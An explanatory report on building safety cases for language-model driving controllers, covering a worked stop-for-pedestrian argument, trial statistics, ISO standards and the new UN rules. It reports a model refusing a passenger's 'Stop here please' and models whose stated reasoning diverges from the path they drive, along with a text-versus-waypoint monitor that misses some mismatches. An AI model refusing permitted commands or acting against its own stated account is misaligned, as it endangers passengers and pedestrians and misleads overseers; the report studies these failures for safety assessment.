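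Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that thirty commands are too few to estimate how often the model refuses. But one refusal disproves the claim that it always obeys a command to stop, so they marked parts of their argument as incomplete. Their conclusion that models that reason before answering are unsuitable for cars is too broad, because they tested only general-purpose models. NVIDIA reported a delay of 99 milliseconds for its purpose-built model.

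Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, started their safety case for SimLingo with a hazard analysis. They listed the system's intended functions and nine driving situations, such as reversing or crossing an intersection. For each combination, they worked out what would happen if the function failed and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They used the ratings to set goals such as "SimLingo is able to reject dangerous instructions".

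The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only inside the CARLA simulator. The method's last step is to search the system's documentation for evidence that supports each goal. An assessor should search just as hard for evidence that a goal has not been met, which a developer's own documents are less likely to contain.

### A worked argument

Suppose the hazard is that a driverless shuttle's model writes that it will stop for a pedestrian, but the shuttle doesn't stop. The shuttle operates by day, on mapped city streets, at up to 10 metres per second. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, and the safety argument holds only within them.

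The developer wants to claim that the shuttle fails to stop after fewer than one in 10,000 such statements. That claim needs four others to support it:

| Supporting claim | Test or safeguard | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The planned path stops short of the pedestrian | Closed-loop runs that record the gap left in front of her | Alpamayo 1's path ended at rest after 62.1% of stated stops |
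| Later plans keep to the stop | The same runs, continued until she has crossed | Commit2Drive's plans matched its stated decisions 98.2% of the time, but the car's motion matched only 47.6% |
| A monitor catches a path that doesn't stop | A check of the text against the waypoints | The fastest judge caught 23 of 26 mismatches in 0.1 seconds, with false alarms on 22 of 74 matching pairs |
| An independent brake stops the car if the rest fails | A distance rule with its own sensors | By day, eight camera-based detectors missed 18.8% of adults and 41.3% of children on average |

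These figures come from different systems, so together they can't show that any real car is safe. The developer would have to measure all four on the finished shuttle, with children and wheelchair users among the pedestrians, because some models yield to them at different rates.

Say the developer does this and finds that the shuttle carries out 99% of its stated stops. The monitor misses 3 of 26 failures, or 11.5%, and the brake misses one pedestrian in 100. If these failures are unrelated, the chance that all three happen together is

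0.01 × 0.115 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000115,

or about one in 87,000, which is well within the target.

The planner's failures and the brake's are probably related, because a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is hard for both the planner and the brake's sensors. If the brake misses 20% of pedestrians in the scenes where the planner has already failed, the combined rate rises to about one in 4,300 and the claim is false. The monitor's figure is also uncertain, because 3 misses in 26 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 27%.

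The weakest point is therefore the brake's performance in scenes where the planner fails. Ordinary test drives will include few of these. The developer can create more by overwriting the plan so that the shuttle keeps going, and can then check whether the brake stops it for pedestrians who are half hidden or standing against low sun.

Even a successful argument would cover only cases where the model's text and path disagree. If the model wrongly writes that the road is clear and drives on, the two agree, so the monitor can't detect the error. That hazard needs a separate argument, which would have to rely almost entirely on the brake. Evidence like that in the table could justify trials with a trained safety driver, but not removing the driver.

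### How many clean trials are enough

A developer who runs 100 tests without a failure hasn't shown that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

To support a claim that the controller fails in fewer than one in 10,000 trials, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

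| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row is the size of the simulated tests in which Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for a car blocking its lane. (The earlier bound for those runs was 60% because it came from a two-sided interval.) The second is the number of clips Mayumu and colleagues used to test whether Alpamayo's reasoning was faithful, and the third is roughly the number in *Lost in Fog*. The researchers designed these tests to find faults, and tests of this size can do that, but they are too small to show that a fault is rare enough for public roads.

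The trials must also be independent. A controller that plans ten times a second produces 30,000 plans in 50 minutes, but consecutive plans are nearly identical, so those 50 minutes may contain only a few dozen encounters with pedestrians. Repeated runs on the same clip have a similar problem. If m runs per clip have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With three runs on each of 100 clips and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 runs are worth about 115.

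Even one failure in 10,000 may be too many. If 1,000 shuttles each make 20 stated stops a day, that rate means two failures every day. Checking the death rate takes far more testing. The United States had roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024, so a developer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that a car does no worse.

Nobody can drive that far before launch, so developers also count near misses, which are more common. In October 2026, the European Commission gave UN experts an analysis of recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Such a measure can warn developers early, but a language-model controller may fail in ways it would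 miss, such as misreading a traffic light on an empty road.

A new version of the model also needs new trials. Alpamayo 1.5 followed its text much more than Alpamayo 1 did, so thousands of clean runs with the older model would show little about how a false sentence affects the newer one.

### What the safety standards cover

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, a 2025 paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, lists four standards that matter here. They divide the work roughly as follows:

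| Standard | What it covers | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Harm from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug | A model that writes a false sentence may be running exactly as built |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough | The error may depend on a random seed or a change of wording, so its triggers are hard to list |
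| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The carmaker may not know what a general-purpose model was trained on |
| UL 4600 (2023) | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | It leaves developers to decide what evidence would show that stated reasoning is reliable |

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could prevent the harm. A driverless car that fails to stop for a pedestrian gets the highest rating, because the injury could be fatal, crossings are common and nobody is at the wheel. But the extra rigour this rating requires is aimed at faults in hardware and ordinary software. If the planner doesn't follow its own written reasoning, nothing has broken, and the problem falls under ISO 21448. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 paper, describes that standard as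 covering hazards from "correct but inadequate function".

Feakins and colleagues see the carmaker's limited control over the model as the biggest gap. Carmakers have been able to require suppliers to document a purpose-built network from data collection to testing. With a general-purpose model, another company has already decided how to build and test it, and the carmaker can do little more than select a model, test it, add instructions and monitor it. Further training can also have side effects even when the data looks harmless. The researchers cite 2023 work in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened a model's safety training.

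ISO/PAS 8800 discusses value alignment, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and the intent of the system, but Feakins and colleagues note that it gives the subject only a few short sections. It suggests, among other things, specifying values for the model, which for a language model usually means written instructions. The researchers cite critics who compare this to "a fox guarding the henhouse", because the same model that might misbehave has to interpret the instructions.

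The model's refusal of "Stop here please" is hard to categorize. Feakins and colleagues class it as an alignment failure, because developers train general-purpose models to refuse some requests and this one refused too much. It could equally count as an inadequate function under ISO 21448. The label affects who has to fix the problem, since a carmaker can't retrain a closed model and may have to handle the word "stop" outside the language model.

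### What regulators require

In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two texts because countries regulate cars under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of the other treaty, which include the United States and China. Not all of them require approval before sale, and each decides how to bring the regulation into its own law.

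Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. In its treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

The rules centre on the safety case. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley (2026), the draft global regulation required manufacturers to run a safety management system with regular audits, define the operational design domain, test on tracks, on roads and in credible simulations, and report safety problems once the cars are in use. It also required the car to record safety data. The draft set no numerical limits and prescribed no technology. The required standard is a "competent and careful human driver", and proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers explain how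 they interpret that phrase.

This flexibility lets a regulator judge a language-model controller without waiting for a new test, but it also makes approval depend heavily on how well the regulator can question the manufacturer's argument. Britain reported in September that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them. Its representatives also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers. They warned that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear, which is close to the problem Feakins and colleagues describe.

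National rules vary:

- **United States:** In March 2026, Sidley reported that there was no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the general safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began updating its voluntary guidance in July, with safety cases among the proposed topics, and is taking comments until July 2027. A bill introduced in February, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand its authority.
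- **European Union:** Vehicles need approval before sale, and the EU already has type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, its legal database. Driver-assistance systems come under a separate UN regulation, also on EUR-Lex, under which the driver remains responsible and must watch the road at all times.
- **China:** The government has said it will base its national standard on the structure of the global regulation, according to All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles*.

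None of these rules appears to require a car to explain its decisions in words, or to give a manufacturer credit if its car does. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to help authorities interpret the recorded data, but that help comes from the company, not the driving model. A manufacturer could still offer the model's stated reasoning as evidence in its safety case, but it would then have to show that the reasoning is true and that the car's path depends on it.

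The rules may become more specific. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group to consider requirements for end-to-end systems. In its paper, Japan pointed out that it is hard to see how such a system decides, reproduce what it did, or find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands has proposed regulating how companies manage their AI instead of testing the AI itself, partly to avoid re-approving every model update. That would save manufacturers a lot of work, but their internal checks would have to catch any update that changes how a controller responds to its own text.

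### Which cars use language models

Regulators don't publish a list of vehicles with language-model components, so most of what is known comes from the companies. The companies use "VLA" (vision-language-action) loosely, even though a model that talks to passengers is very different from one that plans the path.

Voice assistants are the most established use of language models in cars, and they don't need to affect the driving. Feakins and colleagues also cite Wayve's LINGO-2 (2024) as an example of a language model that explains a car's decisions. They report that carmakers have said they intend to use language models in automated control, but most of the paper's examples of systems that turn words into driving commands come from research.

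In 2025, Li Auto began supplying Chinese owners with what it calls a VLA (vision-language-action) driver model. According to the company, the model plans the car's path, but as driver assistance (Level 2), so the driver must supervise it. XPeng announced in November 2025 that the second version of its VLA would no longer translate what it perceives into language, which may leave assessors with no stated reasoning to check.

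Waymo operates without a human driver in defined areas (Level 4). In December 2025 it described a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that helps its system interpret rare scenes. That model passes information to another network, which generates the trajectories. Waymo trains smaller models on the outputs of the large ones, and the smaller models run in the car. As with Alpamayo, tests of the large models are therefore only indirect evidence about the models on the road.

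### Crashes and explanations as evidence

No public crash investigation appears to have named a language-model component as the cause. This is weak evidence that these components are safe, because they are new, few of them control a car without supervision, and a crash report can record that automation was engaged without identifying the network that planned the path.

Finding the cause of a crash would be difficult even with full access. Suppose a car hits a cyclist after its model generated the sentence "keep lane, the road is clear". The model may have failed to detect the cyclist, or it may have detected her and omitted her from the text. In either case, the false sentence may or may not have affected the car's path. Rerunning the model may not produce the same sentence.

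The investigator could separate some of these explanations by editing the sentence and rerunning the planner, as researchers do. This requires the original images, the ego history, the exact version of the model and its random seed, as well as the text and trajectory. If the recorder saved only the text, which is the easiest part to read, the investigator would struggle to interpret it.

Stated reasoning can help engineers find faults. An engineer with 10,000 recorded drives can search the text for every mention of a nonexistent speed bump, which would take far longer with video alone. If false reports of speed bumps cluster around one kind of road marking, the engineer has found something to fix, whether or not the text caused the braking. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, go further and count chain-of-thought reasoning among the guardrails that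 keep a model's logic in line with traffic rules. It can serve that purpose only if the path follows the reasoning, and in several of the models tested, the path often departs from it.

Explanations can also make people trust a car more than they should. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues present it as a benefit that passengers understand a car better and feel safer when it explains its decisions. But when the Commit2Drive tests replaced the commentary of SimLingo, the system in their case study, it followed the replacement in only 32% of frames. A passenger who feels safer because of that commentary is relying on something that often has little connection to where the car goes next.

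The risk is greatest in cars that need supervision. A driver who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" on a screen has a reason not to brake, and if the car doesn't slow down, the driver will have lost part of the second available to stop it. A manufacturer that wants to show such messages should therefore first test whether drivers who see a wrong message intervene more slowly than drivers who see no message.
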